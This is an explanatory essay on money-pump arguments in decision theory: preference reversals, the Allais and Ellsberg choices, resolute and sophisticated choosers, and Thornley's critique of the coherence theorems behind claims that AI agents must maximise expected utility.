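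Economists went on to study reversals together with arbitrage, which means profiting from mismatched prices. An early example is *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). The clearest evidence of learning comes from *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990). Whenever a subject's choices and prices conflicted, the experimenters forced the subject through a cycle of losing trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that these subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and continued to do so with new pairs of bets.

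Chu and Chu's subjects could not refuse the trades. The experiment therefore shows that people learn when an experimenter makes them trade on their inconsistent answers, but not that they would have accepted all three trades if they could have refused.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the learning extended even to purely hypothetical lotteries, including some whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects stopped reversing mainly by lowering their prices for $-bets. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by describing money pumps to people without taking any money from them. Pumping also lowered the prices that people later put on unlikely prizes outside preference-reversal tasks. People may simply have learned to put lower prices on unlikely prizes, which removes the reversal without any general habit of checking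 their answers against each other.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that this shows much about ordinary markets, where people rarely meet a transparent money pump outside a confidence trick. They tested whether repeated trading would correct reversals on its own. Their $-bet offered a 19% chance of £18 and their P-bet an 81% chance of £4. In groups of five or seven, 175 students priced both bets in auctions, each repeated for six rounds, and then chose between them. The median bid or asking price set the market price.

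With selling prices from the first round, 49 students had chosen the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher, and 10 had done the opposite. With prices from the sixth round, the numbers were 42 and 19. The total number of students whose choices and prices disagreed therefore rose from 59 to 61, and with buying prices it rose from 49 to 53. Direct exploitation corrected people quickly, while six rounds of ordinary trading barely helped. Anyone who argues from human learning to machine training has to account for this difference.

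An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether was more encouraging, with the two kinds of reversal about equally common after five rounds of a different auction. But that auction set the price at the second-lowest asking price, and Loomes and colleagues point out that sellers tended to move toward prices they had already seen. This would lower the price of the $-bet in particular, because people are less sure what it is worth, so some reversals could disappear without anyone having noticed a mistake.

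### A cycle, two procedures or chance

One possible explanation is that people have cyclic preferences and report them accurately. Someone might prefer the $-bet to a sure $5, a sure $5 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. This person should price the $-bet above $5 and the P-bet below it. Regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them, allows such preferences. A 1991 experiment found more cycles in this direction than in the other, but most responses weren't cyclic, and random variation might account for the difference.

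Lichtenstein and Slovic preferred a different explanation, that people use one procedure for pricing and another for choosing. To price an attractive bet, people start from the prize and adjust downward for everything else, usually by too little. The P-bet needs hardly any adjustment, so the error mostly inflates the price of the $-bet. People don't start from the prize in this way when they choose between the bets.

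The 49 pairs in their second experiment support this account. The larger the possible loss on the $-bet compared with the P-bet, the more students chose the P-bet, with a correlation of 0.82. This difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many students priced the $-bet higher, but had almost no correlation with their choices. One student said of his choosing and pricing, "It's just that they're two different models," and saw no need to change either.

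The remaining explanation is chance. To test it, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a student truly prefers the P-bet with probability p, in both tasks, and reports the opposite with some fixed error rate in each. Let a be the share of cases in which students chose the P-bet and priced it higher, and b the share in which they chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher. Let c and d be the shares in which they chose the $-bet and priced the P-bet or the $-bet higher, respectively. The error rates cancel out, which leaves

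p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment the shares were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The right-hand side was also above 0.25 in the other two experiments. Even at p = 0.5, the closest possible value, the model implies that b and c are equal.

This test rules out only errors that are equally likely whichever bet the person truly prefers. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, show how a different kind of randomness can produce a lopsided result. Suppose people pick each bet half the time when choosing between the two, and half the time when choosing between that bet and a moderate sum of money, which is the same for both bets. Their choices about the $-bet are more variable, so against a somewhat larger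 sum they still pick the $-bet 27% of the time but the P-bet only 7%. If each choice is independent, the chance of a cycle in the usual direction is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 2.6%, although nobody has an underlying cycle.

Incentives affect how well random error explains the data. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier experiments and found that a model of stable preferences with random error fit the results well when the incentives encouraged truthful answers. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, the data reject such a model for purely hypothetical gambles, but not once subjects see the gambles played out, even without being paid. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over choices they went on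 to contradict. People often choose slowly when two options seem close, which would leave more room for error, but this is hard to reconcile with the strong preferences that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reported.

Loomes and Pogrebna tested for true cycles by working out prices from repeated choices. They gave 101 people a $-bet with a 30% chance of £40 and a P-bet with a 70% chance of £15. Each person chose four times between each bet and each sure whole-pound amount from £4 to £12, and eight times between the two bets. Someone who usually chooses a bet over a sure £7, but not over a sure £8, values it at about £7.50. By this measure, only 10 of the 101 people had a strict reversal in either direction. But the usual pattern was strong when Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state prices directly.

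This is good evidence that most of the effect comes from the difference between pricing and choosing. Tversky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a 1990 experiment, attributing perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect to intransitivity. Loomes and Pogrebna are cautious about that estimate because preset sums of money can miss the narrow range in which a person's preferences cycle. Their experiment covers many sums, but only one main pair of bets.

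If people use different procedures to price bets and to choose between them, they may have two rankings, each transitive, rather than one inconsistent ranking. A trader can still profit from anyone bound by both sets of answers. But someone offered a bet for $7.00 is choosing between the bet and cash, and Loomes and Pogrebna's results suggest that many people who would name $7.00 as their price would turn the offer down.

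The direction of the reversal may depend on the unit of the price. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that people unsure of a bet's value can name a high price for the $-bet without being obviously wrong, because its prize is large. They expected the opposite pattern if people priced bets in probabilities. Suppose people are asked what chance of winning £60 would be as good as each of Loomes and Pogrebna's bets. They could sensibly answer anything up to 70% for the P-bet, but no more than 30% for the $-bet. Someone might therefore choose the $-bet but value the P-bet at a 35% chance of £60 and the $-bet at 25%. A trader could sell this person the P-bet for a 35% ticket, swap it for the $-bet, and buy that back for a 25% ticket. The person would have lost ten percentage points of the chance of winning £60. Butler and Loomes found some evidence in 2007 that people's uncertainty about their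 preferences varies in the way MacCrimmon and Smith's suggestion requires.

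## The Allais choices: a preference that reverses once a chance event is settled

Choosing a bet and pricing one are different tasks, so people who contradict themselves between the two may just be using two procedures. The choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 leave less room for that explanation, because the task is the same both times and only the odds change. Yudkowsky uses a version with these numbers:

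| | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose 1A and 2B. A certain $24,000 seems better to them than a slightly larger prize they might not win. But when they will probably win nothing anyway, another $3,000 seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

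No utility function fits both choices. Let a, b and z be the utilities of $24,000, $27,000 and nothing. Preferring 1A requires the first line below. Multiplying it by 0.34 and adding 0.66z to both sides gives the second:

a > (33/34)b + (1/34)z

0.34a + 0.66z > 0.33b + 0.67z

But the second line is a preference for 2A. The proof works for any values of a, b and z, so the fact that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot can't explain the choices. They conflict with independence because choice 2 is a 34% chance of facing choice 1.

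Allais's original choices add a common prize instead of scaling down the odds. In dollars, they look like this:

| Lottery | 1% of cases | 10% of cases | 89% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

L1 and L2 are identical in the last column, and so are L3 and L4. Outside that column, L3 is the same as L1 and L4 is the same as L2. Someone who obeys independence and prefers L1 to L2 must therefore prefer L3 to L4, yet many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

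Between 27% and 61% of people violated expected utility theory in the main experiments up to 1979, according to Mongin's *The Allais Paradox* (2018). The highest figure comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who chose their numbers to bring out the effect. Allais found 46% in a survey he began in 1952 but did not report until 1979. People violate the theory more often in scaled-down choices like Yudkowsky's than in choices with a common prize.

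Mongin also warns that these experiments don't show whether people violate independence or reject the assumption that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a single draw with the same overall odds. The difference matters for the pump because it works in stages. Someone who picks 2B as a single draw, but would want the certain $24,000 from the start if the game had two stages, would not pay for the first trade below.

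### A switch and a die

Yudkowsky's pump starts with the roll of a hundred-sided die at noon. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the agent wins nothing. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B pays $27,000 unless a 34-sided die shows 34, in which case it pays nothing.

The switch starts at A, so before noon the agent has a 34% chance of $24,000. It would rather have a 33% chance of $27,000, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die then shows 12, and the agent must choose between a certain $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. It prefers the certain $24,000, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. The switch is now at A again, and the agent has spent two cents. If the die had shown more than 34, the agent would have spent only the first penny, but would still have gained nothing from it.

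The pump also works without money changing hands. Suppose the die has a thousand sides, and the game continues if it shows 340 or less. Instead of charging a penny for the first switch, the trader lowers this limit to 339. Setting B then gives the agent a 0.339 × 33/34 chance of $27,000, or about 32.9%. The agent accepts if its preference for 2B is strong enough to outweigh losing a tenth of a percentage point. If the game continues, the agent wants the certain $24,000, and the trader lets it switch back for free.

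The agent ends up with a 33.9% chance of $24,000 when it could have kept a 34% chance. The outcome differs only on a roll of 340, when the agent now wins nothing instead of $24,000. No roll leaves it better off, so it has followed a dominated strategy. It loses $24 on average.

### Three choosers, two games

Suppose the agent knows all this in advance, including that the trader will offer the switch back to A only if it accepts the first offer. It has three options: refuse and keep a 34% chance of $24,000, accept and stay at B for a 32.9% chance of $27,000, or accept and switch back for a 33.9% chance of $24,000. Before the roll, it ranks the chance of $27,000 highest and the 33.9% chance of $24,000 lowest.

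A naive chooser picks the plan with the best result without asking whether it will stick to it. It accepts, intending to stay at B, then changes its mind after the roll and ends up with a 33.9% chance of $24,000. A sophisticated chooser predicts that it would switch back, so it refuses, because accepting would only reduce its chance of $24,000 from 34% to 33.9%. A resolute chooser accepts and stays at B. It also gives up a tenth of a percentage point, but it gets the 32.9% chance of $27,000 that it wanted in the first place.

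The sophisticated chooser is safe in this game, but a small change lets the trader exploit it. Suppose the switch starts at B, which gives the agent a 33% chance of $27,000. If the game continues after the roll, the trader will offer a free switch to A. Before the roll, the trader offers to cancel that later offer in return for lowering the limit from 340 to 339. The sophisticated chooser knows that it would take the free switch, which would leave it with a 34% chance of $24,000. It prefers a 32.9% chance of $27,000, so it accepts the lower limit, even though it could have kept its 33% chance by refusing both offers.

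| Chooser | Switch starts at A | Switch starts at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 33.9% chance of $24,000 (could have kept 34%) | 34% chance of $24,000 |
| Sophisticated | 34% chance of $24,000 | 32.9% chance of $27,000 (could have kept 33%) |
| Resolute | 32.9% chance of $27,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

The second game doesn't work on the naive chooser, who won't pay for protection it doesn't expect to need. A trader therefore has to know which kind of agent it is dealing with, and neither game works on the resolute chooser.

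The sophisticated chooser counts as pumped on the usual definition, which is Gustafsson's, because it pays for something it could have kept for free. This is so even though it foresaw everything and made the best choice available given how it would later behave. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay against the axiom, originally described such agents as immune, but it now includes a correction after Thornley raised this objection. Gustafsson criticizes the agent's preferences rather than its first choice, which may well be rational given those preferences. They are the reason the agent can't rely on itself to keep the 33% ticket.

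### Gustafsson's argument for independence

The second game applies Gustafsson's general argument to Yudkowsky's prizes. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture pB + (1 − p)C to the mixture pA + (1 − p)C. It starts with the mixture it prefers. If the chance event with probability p occurs, an exploiter will offer it A in exchange for B. Before the event, the exploiter offers to cancel that trade for a small fee. The agent foresees that it would make the trade and end up with the mixture it likes less, so it pays the fee. It could have kept its original mixture for free by refusing both offers.

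This pump is more robust than the persistent pump for cyclic preferences. Accepting the first offer ends the agent's choices, so the agent doesn't have to trust its own judgment at points it could reach only by making a mistake. But it does have to satisfy what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Most defenders of the Allais choices reject this principle.

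The pump works against agents whose preference reverses outright, but the full axiom also rules out preferring A to B while being indifferent between the two mixtures. Gustafsson handles this case by making A slightly worse, but not so much worse that the agent stops preferring it to B. The agent then prefers the mixture containing the original A to the one containing the worsened A. Since it is indifferent between the original mixture and the one containing B, transitivity implies that it prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing the worsened A, so its preference now reverses outright. An agent might also have no ranking of the mixtures at all, and Gustafsson needs completeness to exclude that possibility. The case against the Allais choices therefore rests on fewer assumptions than the case for the whole axiom.

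He also has a pump for agents whose preference between two lotteries reverses when an outcome that both share changes. To run it with Allais's original lotteries, let a fair coin give the agent L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, the agent can pay a little to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, and an agent with the usual preferences would do so in either case. But look at the overall odds before the toss:

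| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep L3 on heads and L2 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Pay for L4 on heads and L1 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The exchanges make no difference to the odds, so the agent would be paying for nothing. A sophisticated chooser sees this before the toss but knows it would make the exchange anyway, so it accepts if the exploiter offers to cancel both exchanges for a smaller fee. Gustafsson's argument assumes that the agent prefers a smaller fee to a larger one when the odds of every prize are the same, and even a very cautious agent can have that preference.

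### What Allais was defending

Textbooks usually present the paradox as evidence about how people behave. Mongin shows that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person may behave. At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, leading supporters of expected utility theory, including Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage, had already conceded that real people don't follow it. They disagreed with Allais about whether a rational person must. (In a conversation on the fringes of the conference, Allais gave Savage one or more choice problems and got him to violate his own theory.)

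Allais thought that rationality in the abstract requires a person to rank the options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefer a stochastically dominated lottery. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some level. Someone who prefers L1 and L4 can meet all three requirements. To show that nothing further is needed, Allais proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", which meant looking at what people do when we have independent grounds for considering them rational.

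He gave two reasons for the choices themselves. A very prudent person may value certainty, which only L1 offers. More generally, the value of one chance in a lottery may depend on what the other chances pay, so an 11% chance of $1 million may be worth a different amount when the other 89% also pays $1 million than when it pays nothing.

These reasons justify each choice on its own, but they don't solve the problem of switching. A prudent agent can reasonably go for the larger prize before the roll, when certainty isn't available, but the same prudence makes the agent switch back once the roll makes certainty available. When Samuelson defended independence at the conference by considering choices in stages, Allais dismissed the argument as irrelevant, which leaves the pump unanswered.

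### Disappointment as part of the prize

A simpler defence is that the choices don't violate independence. A person who gives up a certain $24,000 and wins nothing is likely to feel awful, while a person who loses at 2B would probably have lost anyway. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore counts the frustration as part of the outcome, as Gustafsson does with suspense. If "nothing, and considerable frustration" is a different outcome from "nothing, and a little frustration", a utility function can fit both choices. Thornley makes the same objection to *On The Independence Axiom*, which treats the choices as rational violations of independence.

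A person whose choices really come from frustration should also be safe from the switch. In the staged game, losing at B after the roll means having turned down a certain $24,000, which is as frustrating as losing at 1B. Someone who foresees this will like B less before the roll than they like 2B on its own. If they still think B is worth the fee, they have no reason to switch back, because they learn nothing new from the roll about how a loss would feel.

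*On The Independence Axiom* replies that this move makes the axiom impossible to violate, because describing the outcomes in enough detail can make any pattern of choices consistent with it. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. People can rationally care about frustration, but he denies that they can rationally care, for its own sake, about whether someone has pumped them.

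One of the essay's readers proposed a study to separate the explanations. The prize would go to a charity, and the person choosing would be guaranteed never to learn the result. They would have no disappointment to avoid, so people who still made the Allais choices would be violating independence after all. Nobody in the discussion knew of such a study.

### Risks already run

The remaining defenders accept that the choices violate independence but argue that the agent need not switch back. *On The Independence Axiom* explains the basis for this argument. In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two assumptions about choices made in stages. One is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan it made at the start. The other is consequentialism, which here means that the agent considers only what is still possible, much like Gustafsson's separability.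 An agent that keeps its plans but gives up consequentialism can violate independence without giving any trader a way to profit.

Mark Machina took this route in 1989. In his best-known example, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright, because a toss is fairer. Suppose Abbie wins the toss. If the mother considered only what was still possible, she would again prefer a toss to giving Abbie the treat, and would keep tossing for ever. Instead she gives Abbie the treat, because Ben has had his chance. Machina holds that a risk can still matter after it has passed. An agent that reasons this way and survives the die roll still counts the 66% chance of nothing that it faced, so it still prefers B and has no wish to switch back.

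The mother's case is persuasive, but perhaps only because she cares about fairness. If we describe the outcome as "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss", her preferences satisfy independence. Fairness doesn't explain the choice involving the die, since no one is treated unfairly whichever way it lands. It is therefore harder to see why rolls that didn't happen should make the agent give up a certain $24,000.

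Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, relies on commitment instead. Gustafsson thinks the theory loses its appeal once someone explains how the commitment works. If the agent still prefers A after the roll but stays at B, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, and its reasons for making the plan no longer apply. If making the plan changed its preferences, the agent escaped by giving up the preferences under criticism. If it made itself unable to switch, it had an extra option at the start, which the exploiter can remove or make expensive. The agent might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers that irrational, since having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

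This is a strong case against resolute choice as a theory of rationality, if one accepts that only the future should matter. It is much weaker as a prediction about artificial agents, because a designer could write a program that works out a complete plan and then executes it. The trader would gain nothing from that program, even if resolute choice is irrational. Premise 1 of the coherence argument, that any violation exposes an agent to a dominated strategy, therefore fails for resolute agents that violate independence.

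*On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents. He argued that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it observes that it isn't in them. "Updateless" agents, which choose a policy for all possible observations at once, keep caring about those worlds. But an updateless agent could still rank its policies by expected utility, and early proposals for such agents had them do so. The ability to keep a plan therefore makes it safe for an agent to violate independence without giving it a reason to.

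### Buchak's risk weights

Lara Buchak offers such a reason in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks that besides deciding how much each outcome is worth, a rational agent may decide how much to care about the worse possibilities. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

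value = u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P₃)(u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

The outcomes are ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than they do under expected utility.

Take utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. With r(p) = p², L1 is worth 1 and L2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers L1. L3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and L4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so it prefers L4. These are the Allais choices. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would give L2 a value of 1.09 and choose it over L1. (Squaring doesn't reproduce the choices in Yudkowsky's version, because it reduces 2A and 2B in the same proportion. That requires a different r.)

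The formula describes an attitude to risk many people would recognise in themselves, and it gives the choices a clearer rationale than Allais did. But it doesn't protect an agent from exploitation, since a sophisticated agent with these weights would pay the fee in Gustafsson's coin pump. Elga and Gustafsson list Buchak among the philosophers who appeal to resolute choice to block arguments of this kind, so her defence depends on whether McClennen's succeeds.

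### The argument from growth rates

*On The Independence Axiom* tries to avoid Gustafsson's objections by using ideas from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Ergodicity economics starts from the point that an average over many people can differ from what happens to one person over time. Suppose a fair coin raises your wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. The average result of a toss is a 5% gain. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep betting everything, you will almost certainly end up with very little.

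In ergodicity economics, an agent should maximise the growth rate of its wealth over time. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, as in this bet, and expected wealth when they only add. According to the essay, an agent that follows this rule may prefer A to B when the rest of its lottery involves multiplicative gains, but B to A when the rest involves additive gains, which violates independence. The agent is still safe from pumps because it optimises its whole path through time and never reconsiders.

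Thornley objected that the essay doesn't address Gustafsson's argument that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The author replied that an agent devoted to long-run growth does neither, because it wants the same thing at every point. This amounts to Machina's answer, since the agent avoids switching back only if its preference after the roll still depends on branches that didn't occur. Whether that dependence is reasonable was the original question.

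Thornley also questioned the essay's use of other theories that relax independence as evidence that the axiom is too demanding. As he remembers them, two of these theories, John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. He mentions Buchak as an exception. The author answered that it is still significant that separate research programmes all drop the same axiom. But if the evidence is that people violate independence, the supporters of expected utility theory at the Paris conference already knew that.

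Other readers doubted that the growth-rate agent violates independence. One pointed out that an ordinary expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility makes the same choices whenever gains multiply. The author agreed about that case but said the two differ when gains add. Another reader found a problem with the essay's treatment of Allais. According to the essay, an agent with a large safety net can take more risk elsewhere. But in Allais's lotteries people do the reverse, taking the safe option when the common 89% chance pays $1 million and the risky one when it pays nothing.

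The essay is right that an agent can violate independence without being exploitable. McClennen had already shown how, and the argument from growth rates adds little support.

### Bets with unknown odds

So far the agent has known all the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which some odds are unknown, so the bets are not lotteries in the strict sense. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $100 if it lands tails. A third pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls is red, and a fourth pays $100 if it is black, but the agent doesn't know how many of each there are. Many people prefer the heads ticket to the red one and also the tails ticket to the black one. They can't be doing this because they think red is unlikely, since they would then prefer the black ticket to the tails one. They are averse to ambiguity, which means they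 prefer bets with known odds.

Ellsberg denied that such people throw away utility. In a January 2026 manuscript, Elga and Gustafsson argue that these people do, using a pump that doesn't depend on any particular theory of ambiguity. They first show that the agent can foresee a reversal in its own preferences. Suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

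If they match, the heads and red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for tails and black. If they don't match, heads pays exactly when black does, and red exactly when tails does. There are then two possibilities:

- On learning that there is no match, the agent ranks red at least as high as heads. It prefers heads now, but it knows that it will rank red at least as high whatever it learns.
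- On learning that there is no match, the agent prefers heads to red. It must then also prefer black to tails, because those tickets pay in the same cases. It prefers tails now, but it knows that it will rank black at least as high whatever it learns.

The pump resembles the second switch game. In the first possibility, suppose the agent holds a heads ticket with a small penalty. A trader plans to announce whether the coin and ball match and then offer to exchange the ticket for a red one without the penalty. The agent knows that it would accept after either announcement. Before the announcement, however, it prefers a heads ticket to the red ticket, even with a slightly larger penalty, so it pays the trader to cancel both the announcement and the offer. It could have kept its original ticket without paying by refusing both deals. In Elga and Gustafsson's version for naive choosers, the agent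 starts with a red ticket that carries a small bonus and exchanges it for a heads ticket with a penalty. After the announcement, it exchanges that for a red ticket without the bonus.

Earlier arguments of this kind relied on stronger assumptions about the agent's preferences or its ability to predict. This one assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so as it learns, and that possibilities it has ruled out no longer affect how it compares tickets. Elga and Gustafsson point out that the last assumption is compatible with several theories that permit ambiguity aversion. But an agent of Machina's kind would violate it, and a resolute chooser could keep its heads ticket through every announcement. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that use ambiguity only to break exact ties, because they would never pay to avoid it.

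## Agents that leave some lotteries unranked

Unlike almost every agent so far, the next one can't compare every pair of tickets. It wants a week in Rome and the return of a lost wedding album, and has no settled view about which matters more. A trader deals in three tickets: a 50% chance of Rome, a 49% chance of Rome, and a 50% chance of the album. The agent prefers the 50% Rome ticket to the 49% one, but doesn't rank the album ticket against either.

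The agent has a preferential gap between the album ticket and each Rome ticket, which is different from being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, transitivity would make it indifferent between a 50% and a 49% chance of Rome, but it prefers the 50% chance. Thornley's test for telling the two apart, in *There are no coherence theorems*, is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. An agent with a preferential gap still has no preference between the album ticket and a Rome ticket when the chance of Rome rises to 51%.

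The completeness axiom rules out such gaps. An agent that has to choose doesn't automatically satisfy it, because the agent may be picking arbitrarily. An observer can test for this by changing the odds. Suppose the agent takes the album ticket half the time against a 50% Rome ticket, and still half the time against a 51% one, yet always takes the 51% Rome ticket over the 50% one. No single utility function fits those choices.

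Two utility functions can together represent the preferences of an agent that leaves some lotteries unranked. Suppose the agent prefers one ticket to another only if both functions give it a higher expected utility. The first function assigns 1 to Rome and 0.8 to the album, the second assigns 0.8 to Rome and 1 to the album, and both assign 0 to winning nothing.

| Ticket | First function | Second function |
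| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of Rome | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 49% chance of Rome | 0.49 | 0.392 |
| 50% chance of the album | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both functions rank the 50% Rome ticket above the 49% one, but they assign the album different values. So this agent doesn't rank a 50% chance of Rome against any chance of the album between 40% and 62.5%. One of Thornley's readers conjectured that a set of utility functions can always describe transitive preferences with gaps in this way, and Thornley replied that a published theorem establishes roughly this.

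Other readers suggested how a machine might develop gaps in its ranking. Working out a complete ranking may take too much computation, a system may copy its gaps from people, or its designers may train it to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. Another reader expected a capable system to think harder until it knew which option it valued more. That would close a gap that came from haste, but it wouldn't help an agent whose preferences really consist of the two functions above, because the agent has nothing further to find out.

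### A loss the agent may accept but need not

The agent starts with the 50% Rome ticket. The trader offers to swap it for the album ticket, and then offers to swap the album ticket for the 49% Rome ticket. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may make both. It then has a 49% chance of Rome when it could have kept 50%. Thornley credits this pump to Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

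In the pumps for cyclic preferences, the agent wanted each swap. Here it has no reason to make or refuse the swaps, so the pump is "non-forcing". If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap, it ends up with the 49% ticket one time in four. But a trader who can return as often as he likes can do better by offering the album ticket again, then a 48% Rome ticket, and so on. With the two functions above, he can get the agent down to a 41% chance of Rome before it starts to prefer the album.

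To show that rationality requires completeness, Gustafsson needs a pump that the agent can't escape. Thornley lays out his argument. By Decision-Tree Separability, the principle from Gustafsson's argument for independence, whether the second swap is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Those are the album ticket and the 49% Rome ticket, which the agent doesn't rank, so the second swap is permissible. The two swaps together are irrational, because they leave the agent worse off than it could have been. Gustafsson then assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational.

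The result is a general rule that a rational agent must keep what it has if the alternative is a later choice between a worse version of it and something the agent doesn't rank against what it has. With this rule, Gustafsson can build a second pump in which incomplete preferences force the agent toward a loss at every step.

One reader of Thornley's post found the rule unconvincing because it treats unranked options as if they were tied. A slight risk of something worse can break a tie. But if you can't rank an apple against a banana, it would be odd for a tiny chance of ending up with a slightly worse banana to make the first banana better than the apple. The two utility functions support this objection. If the agent expects to make the second swap with probability s after making the first, the first swap scores 0.40 + 0.09s on one function and 0.50 − 0.108s on the other, while keeping the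 Rome ticket scores 0.50 and 0.40. Keeping the ticket is better on both only if s is above about 93%, so an agent that is unlikely to make the second swap doesn't rank the first swap against keeping the ticket.

### Thornley's survey of the theorems

Writers on AI safety have often said that theorems establish premise 1 of the coherence argument, which says that any violation of the axioms can lead to a dominated strategy. Thornley checked the theorems they cite.

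| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't establish the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It isn't about losses or dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Same |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of this kind | Same |
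| Dutch book | Beliefs that break the probability axioms allow a guaranteed loss | It constrains beliefs and leaves preferences open |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It isn't about preferences or losses |
| Complete Class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

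Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities. Omohundro left out completeness, and so assumed that any ranking without cycles ranks every pair of options.

Several readers disliked the title of Thornley's post. They said that "coherence theorem" is a loose label for a family of results that do exist, and that nobody had claimed these results prove every advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Thornley answered that he was disputing premise 1, a weaker claim about what happens in at least some possible situation. The readers' point about labels doesn't support that premise. If the theorems don't establish it, it depends on the money pumps, and the money pump for the completeness axiom is the example with the Rome and album tickets.

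### A policy that avoids the pump

Thornley's answer to the pump is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. In the example, the agent may swap the 50% Rome ticket for the album ticket. If it does, it has turned down a 50% chance of Rome, so it must refuse the 49% ticket when the trader offers it. The agent therefore ends up with either the 50% Rome ticket or the album ticket, and it prefers no other ticket on offer to either of them.

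The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. If the policy did, it would have to forbid some option, say the album ticket, for being worse than the Rome ticket the agent turned down, and leave only a third option that the agent likes even less than the album ticket. By transitivity, the third option is also worse than the Rome ticket. Everything the agent could reach by making the first swap would then be worse than the Rome ticket it already had, so an agent with foresight would not have made the swap.

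A resolute chooser facing the Allais choices may have to override its preference after the die roll. The agent with a gap has no preference between the album ticket and the 49% Rome ticket, so it uses its memory of what it turned down only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice therefore doesn't apply here. The policy still violates Decision-Tree Separability, which may be a defensible principle of rationality. But predicting that machines will follow this principle means assuming that none will keep a record of the options they have declined and act on that record, and Thornley sees no reason to believe that.

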